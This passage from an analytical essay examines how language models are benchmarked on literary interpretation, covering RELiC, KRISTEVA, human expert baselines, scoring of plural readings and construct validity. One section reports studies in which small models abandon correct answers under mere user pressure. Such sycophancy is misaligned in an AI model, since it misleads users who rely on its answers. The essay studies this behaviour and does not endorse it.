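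Thai and colleagues used BM25's two top-ranked sentences as the wrong options because they thought random ones would make the task trivial and wanted to see whether shared words would distract people. Any retriever that favours shared words will tend to rank those two sentences above the correct one, which explains why several retrievers scored below chance. SIM got only 11 percent right with the full context.

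The design may also let a program beat the experts without interpreting anything. On the full test set, BM25 ranked the right passage among its top three only about 3 percent of the time, so in nearly every three-choice item the right answer must be the option with the lowest BM25 score. If *Pride and Prejudice* is typical, a program that always chose that option would score about 97 percent.

In a second round, three experts tried 100 items on which dense-RELiC had ranked the right passage below a thousand others. The wrong options were now the two passages the program had ranked highest. The experts scored 94 percent, which shows that people could solve the items, but comparing this score with the program's is uninformative because Thai and colleagues had chosen only items the program failed. One item was the novel's famous first sentence, which the experts recognised at once, so their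 answer reflected recall rather than interpretation. The item about Mrs. Bennet's "got" is better evidence of a difference in reading, because few people would know that line by heart.

### One expert and forty passages

The human expert on the whole-novel task was one of the two researchers, who had also vetted the items. Thai and Iyyer report that this person attempted 40 items from four novels they had already read, using a searchable copy of each book and Wikipedia's plot summaries, and wrote a short reason for every choice. This took about eight hours, or 12 minutes an item, compared with an average of 45 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

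The expert got 22 items right (55 percent) and Gemini got 25 (62.5 percent). The paper's abstract gives the expert's score as 50 percent, but the body and tables give 55. With either score, the abstract's statement that recent models "can exceed human expert performance" rests on very few items.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval, among other methods, for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. For a proportion *p* of *n* items, its limits are

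[*p* + *z*<sup>2</sup>/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*<sup>2</sup>/4*n*<sup>2</sup>)] / (1 + *z*<sup>2</sup>/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. This gives roughly 40 to 69 percent for the expert and 47 to 76 for Gemini. The more common formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would give nearly the same answer here, but it goes badly wrong at the extremes. Llama 3.3 70B got none of the 40 items right when asked for the quotation alone. The common formula puts its true score at exactly zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 9 percent.

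Overlapping intervals don't prove that two scores are equal. Because both readers tried the same items, a sharper comparison uses only those that one got right and the other got wrong. Gemini must be three ahead on these items. The expert found the passage about Chillingworth's "writhing horror" and Gemini did not, so the most lopsided split possible is four to one. If a fair coin decided five such items, one reader or the other would win at least four of them 37.5% of the time. If the two disagreed on more than five items, a lead of three would be even weaker evidence of a real difference.

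Gemini's lead over the expert also depends on the prompt. When it had to give only the quotation, without an explanation, it got 23 of the 40 right, one more than the expert. Its answers were also longer than the expert's, and the marking method rewards longer answers.

A study that treated the two scores as independent would need about 670 items to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between 55 and 62.5 percent. That is more than twice as many items as exist, and at 12 minutes each they would take 134 hours. Comparing the two readers item by item could reduce the number needed. But adding items would only make this one expert's score more precise. The intervals don't account for the possibility that another English graduate would have scored 40 or 75 percent. Thai and Iyyer acknowledge that a single annotator brings one person's knowledge and biases.

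Having vetted the items could have helped the expert, who may have remembered some answers. Yet the expert failed to identify 18 of the quotations (45 percent), even though they had judged that a reader could identify each one from the book and the criticism. Perhaps a quotation seems easier to identify when one already knows the answer.

### Close reading as a multiple-choice test

*KRISTEVA* (Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) presents a test based on how teachers at the University of Texas at Austin introduce close reading. Its 1,331 multiple-choice questions, of 11 kinds, cover three stages. The reader first identifies a stylistic feature of a passage and says what it does, then chooses relevant context from outside the text, such as history, culture or the author's life, and finally explains how the feature and the context relate to each other.

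In one passage, Medea assures King Creon that she is incapable of hurting kings, then asks, "In any case, how did you ever hurt me?" A reader might identify this as a rhetorical question meant to calm him. Greek audiences knew other stories in which Medea kills people. By connecting the question to this context, the reader can explain why a line that reassures Creon might alarm the audience.

The correct answers come from 49 exam essays, written mostly by first-year students in a course on classical literature. Sui and colleagues dropped essays with marks below 80 percent and used revised versions where students had written them. GPT-4o extracted the features, contexts and connections from the essays, and the instructor checked that each correct answer could have three less reasonable alternatives. Another model, o1-preview, wrote the wrong options for 1,178 of the questions.

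The 19 models, none newer than 2024, scored between 49.7 and 69.7 percent. Random guessing would score 25.5 percent. The best model was Phi-4, a fairly small one from Microsoft. Three doctoral students in the humanities answered a subset of the questions and scored 65.4, 74.7 and 61.5 percent. Their weighted average was 65.6 percent, below Phi-4's 69.7.

Yet according to the abstract, models trail experienced human evaluators on 10 of the 11 tasks. The table shows how both statements can be true. All figures are percentages.

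| Task | Best model on this task | Best evaluator on this task | Evaluators' weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the stylistic feature | 49.3 | 66.7 | 57.1 |
| Locate it in the passage | 98.6 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| Identify its elements | 83.3 | 91.7 | 67.3 |
| Explain its purpose | 67.5 | 71.4 | 60.7 |
| Rank features by significance | 62.3 | 75.0 | 28.8 |
| Explain the feature's effect | 75.6 | 71.4 | 58.5 |
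| Choose relevant context | 67.6 | 75.0 | 69.3 |
| Rank contexts by significance | 35.7 | 66.7 | 25.1 |
| Explain why a context matters | 78.9 | 100.0 | 78.9 |
| Match features with contexts | 47.0 | 71.4 | 52.8 |
| Explain the connection | 91.0 | 100.0 | 78.2 |

The claim about 10 tasks is based on the highest score among the three evaluators on each task. By weighted average, the evaluators lead on three tasks, tie on one and trail on seven. No single evaluator achieved all the scores in the third column. The evaluator who got 75 percent on ranking features got zero on ranking contexts, and the other two got zero on ranking features.

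Taking the best of several small samples inflates a score even when the people are equally good. If three readers would each get half of a certain kind of question right in the long run, and each answers four, the best of the three will score about 71 percent on average. The table also takes the best of 19 models for each task, but each model answered at least 42 questions of every kind, so chance inflates their best scores less.

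Comparing one person with one model is fairer. The second evaluator beat Phi-4 overall and on eight of the tasks, while the other two evaluators scored lower overall. Even this comparison is inexact, because the models' scores cover the whole test and each evaluator answered only part of it.

Sui and colleagues think their baseline underestimates human performance. Two evaluators had trouble getting used to the format, the third felt short of time, and none had time to read all the course materials. These are good reasons to expect a higher average from a better experiment, but they don't justify combining three people's results to represent one ideal reader.

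### Which people, and how many

The choice of people can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) tested this on a much smaller interpretive task, deciding whether "they" in a Reddit comment refers to a group, to nobody in particular, or to one specific person. Hartmann compared 73 human annotators with more than 40 combinations of model and prompt. The best model was Kimi K3, which could search the web.

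| Reader or group | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Best single annotator | 95.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5 |
| Majority vote of 48 annotators | 86.2 |
| Local linguistics students, average | 80.8 |
| Better-performing half of attentive annotators, average | 78.5 |
| Online workers without a language background, average | 69.0 |
| Online workers who said they had one, average | 68.5 |

Kimi K3 did better than every human group, but one student did at least as well as the model. Classifying online workers as experts based on their own claims added nothing. The local students did better than the online workers, but there were only seven students, and the difference was not statistically significant.

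Each annotator labelled 48 of the 174 comments, and the best annotator, a student, may have had a hard set. When Hartmann scored the models on only the comments that student had labelled, the best model got 89.9 percent, and the student's lead grew from about one point to nearly six. Rescoring the models in KRISTEVA on only the questions each evaluator answered would show whether the second evaluator beat Phi-4 on the same questions.

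For literary tests, the kind of expertise also matters. KRISTEVA's evaluators agreed moderately well, with scores between 0.52 and 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The two classicists agreed with each other more than either did with the English specialist. Sui and colleagues suggest that the classicists knew more about the ancient texts, while the English specialist knew more about the theory of criticism behind the questions. With only two classicists and one English specialist, it is impossible to tell whether the difference comes from their fields or from the individuals.

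A majority vote hides disagreement of this kind. If RELiC's experts had split two to one on every item they got right, their majority-vote score would still be 93.5 percent. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks that each had one official answer. On average, people's answers matched the official ones 69.7 percent of the time. The figure for identifying irony was 73 percent, and on some of those items people took opposite sides with high confidence. Ying and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish the full distribution of answers.

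Some human errors also reflect flaws in the test. Hartmann's instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many annotators labelled a "they" that referred to such words as generic, apparently because another part of the instructions supported that label. The models mostly followed the instructions as written. Hartmann accepted that the categories were inconsistent and revised them for later work. Counting the annotators' answer as correct raised their average by only about a point, but a researcher who looked only at the scores would have missed the flaw.

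### The same test for both

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, recommend designing comparisons around what people and programs can each do, giving both the same trials, and following ordinary practice in psychology experiments, including reporting how much people vary and how expert they are. They also recommend recruiting participants from outside the research team. The whole-novel baseline does not meet this standard because it has only one participant, who is also one of the study's authors. Cowley and colleagues criticise an earlier claim that a program had surpassed people at classifying images because that comparison also relied on one person.

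Researchers should report the conditions under which humans and AI were tested, even when they can't match them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, but its requirements for human baselines suit literary tests just as well. Under the standard, developers should say whom they recruited and how, give statistics for the participants' performance, describe any differences between the human test and the AI's, and explain how they elicited the human performance.

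Pay and time belong under that last heading. KRISTEVA's evaluators earned $30 an hour. RELiC's experts received a dollar an item, which at that rate would pay for two minutes of reading, a sixth of the time the expert on the whole-novel task spent. Two minutes may be plenty for three sentences from a familiar book, but it probably isn't enough for a tempting pair of passages in *The Scarlet Letter*.

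Experts' and models' answers should also be marked in the same way. In *KnowMe-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models understand a person from a long narrative, three experts with master's-level training in literature or linguistics wrote answers to the questions. A language model then marked their answers and the models' answers by the same rules, without being told which were which. This removes one source of bias, though an automatic marker could still give higher marks to the models' writing style. Human markers, such as the scholars Foster and colleagues used, may also have preferences. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues reviewed 284 papers by hand and found that researchers who use people to judge long generated texts often leave out details of how they did it.

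### When people are ahead

When human experts outscore a program, their lead shows most clearly that the task can be done. RELiC's experts usually found the quotation the critic had used, so dense-RELiC's failures on the three-choice items can't all be due to an arbitrary answer key. The lead also shows that the experts had something the program lacked, but not what it was.

The human experts had read the novel, so they knew who was speaking in each candidate sentence and what had just happened. Dense-RELiC received each sentence on its own, without this information. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) warns that a difference in behaviour need not reflect a difference in underlying capacity. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models.

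One of Firestone's remedies is to give humans the same limits as machines. Researchers could give English graduates isolated sentences from a novel they had never read and ask them to fill the same kind of gap. If their score fell to around 65 percent, most of the original lead would have come from knowing the story. If it stayed near 85, the experts would be better at seeing what a sentence can support, which is much closer to what RELiC is supposed to test. The opposite remedy is to give the program the whole book. The later study did this, and the best models came close to the expert's score or passed it.

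### When the machine is ahead

A model's win over an expert shows at least that a machine can do the task. That may be all that matters to someone who wants help finding quotations. But it doesn't show that the model interprets better, because the result may depend on something other than interpretation.

On the whole-novel task, much of the difficulty for a person is finding the right passage. *The Scarlet Letter* has about 83,000 words, which would take more than five hours to reread at 250 words a minute. The expert had 12 minutes, a memory of the book and a search box that finds exact words, while Gemini had the full text. Gemini could score higher by considering passages the expert never thought of, even if it were worse at judging between any two passages. To separate searching from judging, researchers could give both the same ten passages from the right part of the book and ask which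 one the critic quoted.

KRISTEVA might favour models for a different reason. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that questions may be easier for models to solve when a model wrote the wrong options. The right answers began as students' work, while o1-preview wrote the wrong ones, so a model might detect a difference in style. If people wrote new wrong options and Phi-4's score fell while the evaluators' did not, that would suggest Phi-4 had been relying on that difference.

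Two readers can also get equal scores while reading differently. Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level performance, which means matching people's accuracy, from human-like performance, which includes making similar mistakes and being uncertain in the same places. Gemini and the expert chose the same wrong but reasonable passage in *Frankenstein*, but they disagreed about Chillingworth. Comparing which of the 40 passages Gemini, this expert and several other experts chose would reveal more about how Gemini reads than the difference between 22 and 25.

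## Scoring interpretation when several readings are defensible

In one *Frankenstein* item from the whole-novel task, the human expert and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same passage, and both were marked wrong. The item concerns the murder trial of Justine, a servant of the Frankenstein family, where Elizabeth, who grew up in the household, speaks in her defence. The critic writes that nobody can hear this testimony and that the jury's response "mimics Frankenstein's own preoccupation". After the gap, the critic adds that the court punishes Justine for ingratitude to her benefactors.

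The expert and Gemini chose the sentence after Elizabeth's speech. In it, the public admires her generosity but turns on Justine, "charging her with the blackest ingratitude". The critic had quoted a passage from before the trial, in which Frankenstein spends a night outdoors and ignores the weather because his imagination is "busy in scenes of evil and despair". Thai and Iyyer explain that this passage supports the remark about his preoccupation. They also accept that several passages may plausibly support one claim.

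The expert and Gemini had been told to choose the passage that best supports the critic's claims. They chose the same passage, which supports two of those claims: that the court ignored Elizabeth and that it punished ingratitude. But the marking program checked whether they had chosen the passage the critic quoted.

### How one fixed answer affects the scores

Suppose that a share *p* of the items have two equally good passages. A reader who always finds a good passage, but can't tell which one the critic preferred, will match the critic on half of those items on average, for an expected score of 1 − *p*/2. If *p* were 0.3, a perfect interpreter would average 85 percent. A program could do better only by using other information, such as memorized criticism or patterns in what critics quote. Near the top of the scale, a higher score might therefore reflect better guessing about critics.

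Nobody has measured *p* for the 292 items. It may be low, because the reviewer kept only items whose quotation seemed identifiable. But even a few items matter in the comparison with the expert, where each of the 40 items is worth 2.5 percentage points. Accepting the *Frankenstein* answer that both gave would raise the expert to 57.5 percent and Gemini to 65 percent, leaving the gap unchanged. If judges accepted five of the expert's 18 wrong answers and two of Gemini's 15, the two would tie at 27 correct answers.

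The original quotation is still useful, and it is easy to check answers against it. A trained reader chose it and published it as evidence, so a program that finds it has almost certainly found a relevant passage. In the Chillingworth item from *The Scarlet Letter*, the words after the gap were evidence against the passage the models chose, so the correct answer wasn't arbitrary.

A mismatch is much weaker evidence than a match. A sensible compromise would be to accept matches automatically and send only the mismatches to experts, which for Gemini would be 103 of the 292 items. The experts could judge these passages without knowing who or what had chosen them. Some original quotations could be mixed in so that the experts couldn't assume every passage was a wrong answer.

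### One correct reading, several, or a community's

Critics often accept several readings of a passage while rejecting others. Which answers a benchmark should accept depends on what makes a reading correct.

If every text has one correct reading, as Hirsch thought, a single answer key for interpretations makes sense in principle. But even Hirsch would have reason to accept more than one passage in a missing-quotation test, because the expert and the critic could agree completely about Justine's trial and still quote different lines.

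If several readings are correct, the answer key has to be a list that can be added to, because nobody can write down every good reading in advance. Some questions about the same text may still have one answer. In *When Models Disagree* (2026), a study of public comments on policy, models identified the commenter's stance with 91 to 96 percent accuracy, but more than half of the comments had several reasonable thematic framings, even with an expert's marking guide.

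Having several correct readings is different from being unsure which one is correct. Foster and colleagues include an item in which someone announces a great deal of backstory and gets the reply "Drop the lore man." "Drop" could mean "share" or "leave out". The ideal answer allows for both, but models often committed to one. The speaker presumably meant only one, so a good reader would divide their confidence between them. Someone who thinks Wordsworth's rocks and trees are both horrifying and consoling doesn't need to divide their confidence between those two readings.

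If correctness depends on a community's standards, as Fish argued, every score needs to be labeled with the community whose standards it reflects. An average across communities can be misleading, because a reading that one school of critics rates 5 out of 5 and another rates 1 gets the same average as one that both rate 3.

*NARRABENCH* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025) classifies questions about stories in a similar way. It lists 50 aspects of narrative that a test could cover. Twenty, such as who is speaking, have one right answer. Eleven, such as the story's genre, have answers that tend to cluster. The other 19, including the story's moral and its allusions, have answers that depend on the reader's perspective.

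They then surveyed 78 benchmarks, of which only 39 had openly available data, and estimated that these cover about 27 percent of their scheme. All but two had a fixed right answer. Nineteen tested the content of the story and two tested how the narrator tells it, but they found none that tested allusion or figurative language.

The 27 percent figure is rough. It includes NoLiMa, which has questions about opera houses and vegans, as a test of characters' attributes, which seems generous. But KRISTEVA, in which readers name a stylistic feature and explain its effect, isn't among the tests that the survey matched to its scheme. Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence about how much each aspect matters to comprehension. Still, nearly all the tests are designed as if there were a single right answer, even though most of the aspects they list don't have one.

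### Three separate judgements

Daniel Hershcovich, Alexander Conroy and Jens Bjerring-Hansen, of the University of Copenhagen, propose a different way of marking in *From annotation to reasoning*. They start from the observation that two scholars can prefer different readings and still agree that both are well supported, or that a third doesn't fit the text. Their procedure has roughly these steps:

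1. Literary scholars write an open question, such as what an allusion contributes to a passage.
2. The model proposes a reading, cites passages, states its assumptions about context, explains how the evidence supports the reading, and says what might change its account.
3. Experts check for identifiable errors, such as invented evidence or a remark attributed to the wrong person.
4. They judge how well the response connects accurate evidence to the reading, which includes the warrant, and how it treats the alternatives.
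5. They judge how plausible the reading is, as a matter of degree.
6. The record keeps each expert's judgements and reasons, with no majority verdict to replace them.
7. An expert criticises the response, and the evaluators compare the versions before and after.

Their example comes from *The Supper at Elsinore*, a story by the Danish writer Karen Blixen. The elderly Madam Bæk reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey. The narrator compares her arrival to entering the "new Jerusalem", the heavenly city of gold and precious stones in the Book of Revelation, and then describes ordinary streets. A reader could connect the heavenly imagery with her failing health and approaching death, or find gentle comedy in the idea of her inspecting heaven as practically as she inspects Copenhagen. Either reading has to account for why she accepts the city and why the narrator, rather than Madam Bæk,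 makes the comparison.

The table applies the three judgements to four responses invented for illustration. The scores, one from each of two experts, are also invented and are out of 5.

| Response | Errors | Support | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The comparison hints at her death. It cites Revelation and her health, and explains why the city looks so ordinary. | None | 4, 4 | 5, 3 |
| The comparison is comic. It cites the plain streets and her practical judgement, and discusses the narrator's role. | None | 4, 4 | 3, 5 |
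| The comparison is comic. It cites nothing. | None | 1, 1 | 3, 5 |
| She expects to grow rich, because the streets are golden. | Invented evidence | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A test with one right answer would have to reject either the death reading or the well-argued comic one. Scoring by agreement alone would give the bare assertion that the passage is comic as much credit as the argued version, because the two are equally plausible. A model could have picked up that assertion from commentary. Judging the support separately makes it much harder to get full credit by repeating it.

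The two readings can both be true of the passage, so experts grade each one separately. When readings exclude each other, Hershcovich and colleagues suggest that each expert divide a total probability of 1 between them. They want to keep an expert's own uncertainty distinct from disagreement between experts. A standard identity does this for two readings. If expert *i* gives one of them the probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, and the average is *p̄*, then

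*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>) + variance of *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

The average on the right measures the experts' own uncertainty, and the variance measures how far they disagree. If two experts both say 0.5, the equation is 0.25 = 0.25 + 0, because they are equally unsure. If one says 1 and the other says 0, it is 0.25 = 0 + 0.25, because each is certain but they contradict each other. The two experts average 0.5 in both cases, so publishing only that average would hide the difference.

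As a test of comprehension, the proposal's advantage over RELiC is that the model has to give reasons. But Hershcovich and colleagues point out that a model's stated reasons may differ from the process that produced its answer. Experts judge only the written argument, which is direct evidence that the model can argue for a reading but weaker evidence about how it arrived at that reading. The proposal is also untried. Hershcovich and colleagues present no new data, and they say that using this distinction to evaluate models still requires empirical testing for reliability.

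### Revising for a reason, or giving in

A model that drops the comic reading after criticism may have recognised a problem, or it may agree with whoever spoke last. Hershcovich and colleagues therefore want experts to check whether a model can both defend a well-supported claim and correct a weak one.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, separately measured how four small open-weight models responded to pressure and to evidence. When a model had answered a factual question correctly, they suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. When it had answered incorrectly, they gave it a note with relevant evidence. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 70.5 percent of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 60.7 percent of its wrong ones when given evidence. Qwen3-8B abandoned only 17.1 percent and corrected 53.7 percent. The overall rate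 of changed answers would not show that the two models differed much more in their response to pressure than in their response to evidence.

Training a model to resist pressure to change its answers can also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. On one set of fact-checking questions, such training reduced Llama's rate of giving in by 32.9 points, but its rate of correcting itself from evidence also fell by about 50 points. Larger models may behave differently, but this result is a reason not to reward a model just for sticking to its interpretation.

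Sometimes an expert gives a reason and applies pressure in the same comment. Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, separate the effects by testing four conditions: neither evidence nor pressure, evidence alone, pressure alone, and both. If *Y* is the model's confidence in the conclusion that both favour, then

effect of evidence = ½[(*Y*<sub>evidence</sub> − *Y*<sub>neither</sub>) + (*Y*<sub>both</sub> − *Y*<sub>pressure</sub>)]

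effect of pressure = ½[(*Y*<sub>pressure</sub> − *Y*<sub>neither</sub>) + (*Y*<sub>both</sub> − *Y*<sub>evidence</sub>)]

Suppose an expert wants to move a model towards the reading about Madam Bæk's death. The expert can offer evidence, in the form of a passage about her health, or apply pressure by merely insisting. With invented figures, the model's confidence in that reading might be 30 percent with neither, 60 percent with the evidence, 35 percent with the pressure, and 65 percent with both. Evidence then adds 30 points and pressure adds 5. Someone who saw only the rise from 30 to 65 couldn't tell whether evidence or pressure had caused it.

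Guo and Cui tried the design on 36 practical scenarios, in fields such as healthcare and finance, and found that broad differences between models could change with the comparison conditions or the answer format. Some instructions made a model move away from whatever the user was urging, which is no better than giving in. In literature, experts must also first agree that a comment contains a reason. A passage about Madam Bæk's health is clearly a reason for the reading about death, but deciding whether it is also a reason against the comic reading requires interpretation.

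### Wider proposals

Kommers and colleagues would change more than how answers are scored. In their account of "computational hermeneutics", they identify three challenges for any system that handles cultural material. The first, situatedness, is that meaning depends on context, so a modern reader of *Huckleberry Finn* relates to the book differently from an American reader when it was first published. The second, plurality, is that several valid readings can coexist. The third, ambiguity, is that readings can also conflict, and resolving all of a poem's ambiguities removes much of its interest.

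They conclude from these that benchmarks should be iterative, include people as well as machines, and measure cultural context as well as the model's output. For RELiC, this could mean asking a program follow-up questions about the passage it chose, checking whether scholars find better evidence with its help, and stating which critical tradition supplied the answers.

The principles are good advice about what to record, but they don't specify which readings a marker should reject. Kommers and colleagues shift the emphasis from accuracy to whether a response is appropriate in its context. The response about golden streets in Copenhagen would be wrong in any context, and the separate check for errors catches it. The paper's warning against a single comprehensive test is more persuasive, because a score for interpreting Blixen may not apply to a legal text or a joke.

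Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, gives more detailed criteria under the name "hermeneutic quality":

- Part–whole integrity: individual claims fit the evidence, and the overall reading keeps the conflicts and exceptions in the text.
- Ambiguity sensitivity: the response identifies each unclear point, gives at least two possible readings of it, and marks later claims that depend on the choice.
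- Plurality: the alternatives differ in their conclusions, evidence or assumptions, and not merely in their wording.
- Evidence discipline: each claim has an exact source or a label saying that it is uncertain or goes beyond the source.
- Procedural reflexivity: the system criticises its draft, and the revision fixes problems that someone else can check.
- User appropriation: people can question the output, change it and use it in their own reasoning.

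Several of these criteria would make the judgement of support more precise. For "Drop the lore man", a marker could check whether the response identifies "drop" as the unclear word and gives both meanings. But Razeghi assesses a person and a model working together, and reserves hermeneutic understanding for people. User appropriation depends on the interface and on what people do with the answer, so a high overall rating wouldn't show that the model comprehended the text. The criteria are also conceptual, and Razeghi doesn't test how consistently markers could apply them.

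### Whether experts can agree about support

One objection to the new methods is that experts are expensive, have their own tastes, and may mark the same answer differently a month later, whereas a machine can compare quotations in seconds. Supporters can reply that experts may agree on how well someone has argued for a reading even when they disagree about the reading itself. If so, their judgements of the argument could be a repeatable measure.

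The closest test of this reply used 500 pairs of short sentences from a collection in which earlier annotators had disagreed. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators to decide whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither, and to explain each answer. At least a month later, the annotators judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its answer.

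In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says that it can cost as much as $5. One annotator thought the second followed from the first, but later rejected their own explanation, as did the other three. All four accepted the explanation that the text gives no maximum price. Two of the three other annotators also accepted the explanation that $5 contradicts 5 or 6 cents, although the annotator who wrote it had changed their mind. By judging the explanations, the annotators eliminated one answer and left two, each supported by most of the annotators who hadn't written its explanation.

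Across all the pairs, agreement on the answers was 0.35 on Krippendorff's alpha. It rose to 0.69 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues kept only answers whose explanations convinced at least two of the other three annotators. An average of 1.28 answers per pair remained, so some pairs still had more than one answer. This is encouraging, but part of the rise comes from the method, because removing answers that other annotators reject tends to make the remaining ones agree. The figures also measure agreement on the answers, while the reply depends on agreement about the quality of the reasons.

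Evidence from texts closer to literature is less favourable. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) examines how classical Chinese histories borrow from earlier works. Cohen's kappa, a similar measure of agreement, was 0.71 for whether a borrowing was a quotation or a paraphrase, but only 0.32 for its function. Similarly, experts might readily agree that Blixen alludes to Revelation but disagree about what the allusion does. The function of a borrowing is part of the reading, so this result doesn't rule out agreement about which readings the text supports.

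More judges can make marks more repeatable. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers marked essays with a Korean writing rubric. For organisation, the reliability of one reader's score was 0.621, and that of the three readers' average was 0.831. The average for content reached only 0.623. The standard formula for *k* readers is

*r*<sub>*k*</sub> = *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

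where *r* is the reliability of one reader. Working backwards gives about 0.36 for one reader's judgement of content, so an average with a reliability of 0.8 would need eight readers. Averaging suits the judgement of support if experts are aiming at the same thing. It doesn't suit plausibility, where differences between experts are part of the result.

This would take a lot of time. Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators each spent about 41 hours on the 500 pairs, a combined total of nearly 20 minutes per pair, and a question about Blixen would take longer. *EVADE* (2025) explores having language models generate and check the explanations instead. But automated judges may reward the wrong things. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) found that where an automated judge's ratings differed most from people's, the judge had favoured literal correspondence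 and correct format, while people looked for interpretive depth.

Writing a better marking guide may not solve this. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tested how well one model could convey about 1,200 concepts to another through labelled examples. People still had moderate to high agreement on 76 percent of the concepts that seemed likely to stay hard to convey, such as "comic voice". This is encouraging for human marking, because people can apparently recognise some qualities consistently even when models can't convey them to each other. It also suggests that an automated judge might struggle with Madam Bæk's comic side, however carefully someone describes it.

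The reply to the objection could be tested by having two panels of scholars with different training grade the same responses to the Blixen question for support and for plausibility. If the panels preferred different readings but gave similar marks for support, the graders would be separating support from plausibility. If each panel consistently found its preferred reading better argued, the marks for support would again mostly measure agreement with the reading.

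## Whether success on one interpretive task carries over to others

Suppose both panels of scholars gave a model high marks for its argument about Madam Bæk's arrival in Copenhagen. The marks would show that the model can argue well about an allusion in one Danish story in answer to an open question. Anyone who credits the model with interpretive skill also predicts that it will do well with other stories and other tasks, such as finding a critic's quotation or rejecting a claim the text doesn't support. Psychologists treat the success of such predictions as central evidence of construct validity.

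### How one test can support another

Nobody can observe an ability directly, and a score on any single test reflects both the ability and the test's peculiarities. A RELiC score may partly reflect knowing what academic critics like to quote. A score on KRISTEVA, the multiple-choice test of close reading, may partly reflect spotting which options a model wrote. If a program does well on both, neither of these explains both results, and success on a third test with different weaknesses would leave even fewer rival explanations.

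Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity) and be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* uses mathematics as an example. If scores on one mathematics benchmark predict scores on another no better than they predict scores on geography trivia, the two mathematics benchmarks may both be measuring general skill at benchmarks, and there is no evidence yet of a separate mathematical ability.

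The simplest formal version treats a model's score on test *i* as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities, plus error:

*x*<sub>*i*</sub> = *L*<sub>*i*1</sub>*f*<sub>1</sub> + *L*<sub>*i*2</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub> + … + *e*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *f*<sub>1</sub> is how much of the first ability the model has, and the weight *L*<sub>*i*1</sub> is how much test *i* depends on that ability. Two tests of interpretation should both have large weights on the same ability, and a test of arithmetic should have a smaller weight on it.

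Benchmark designers often don't check whether success on one task carries over to others. Of the 445 benchmarks that *Measuring what Matters* reviewed, 53.4 percent included at least some evidence of construct validity, and 35.2 percent included a comparison with other benchmarks of similar abilities.

When researchers compare benchmarks, they tend to find that models that score well on one also score well on others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used scores taken from a public leaderboard in July 2026. Across the 96 model configurations with results for all twelve benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. One general factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and it followed release date closely because later models are better at nearly everything. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation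 of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) likewise found that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models, and treated this as a limitation of the benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing.

Success carries over between many tests. In Zhu's data, a model's average on the other benchmarks explained 77 percent of the variation in its scores on benchmarks of professional and agentic work. But none of the twelve benchmarks tests literary interpretation. Scores on two literary tests could also correlate strongly just because newer models do better on both.

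### A test built to need understanding

The argument about RELiC resembles an earlier one about the Winograd schema challenge. In 1972, the computer scientist Terry Winograd discussed the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", they take it to mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader seems to need some knowledge of councils and demonstrations.

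In 2011, Hector Levesque proposed an alternative to the Turing test made of pairs of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. He, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern argued that a machine answering a series of these correctly would very probably be thinking. They wanted pairs that a program couldn't solve by checking which words usually go together. At a contest in 2016, the best program got 58 percent right. By 2019, language models with some extra training got about 90 percent, a few points below people.

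Some of the pairs contained clues, as in "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", where "predators" suggests lions regardless of the rest of the sentence. Researchers built a much larger collection and filtered out items with such clues, but models later did well on that too. In 2023, Davis, Morgenstern and three colleagues accepted that programs had beaten the test but denied that this meant the programs had common sense.

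The original argument assumed that only a thinking machine could do the pronoun task. When a machine did it, people could either conclude that the machine was thinking or give up the assumption, and the score was consistent with both. Sceptics who gave up the assumption were therefore not necessarily changing the standard unfairly. Results on other tasks could have helped people choose, since a program with common sense about councils and demonstrators should be able to use it for more than pronouns. A high RELiC score leaves people with the same choice.

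### Why exams work for people

Teachers routinely infer from a student's success on a few questions that the student will succeed on others, and they are usually right. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) try to explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* why a few exam questions can show that a person understands a concept, and when the same questions would show that a machine does.

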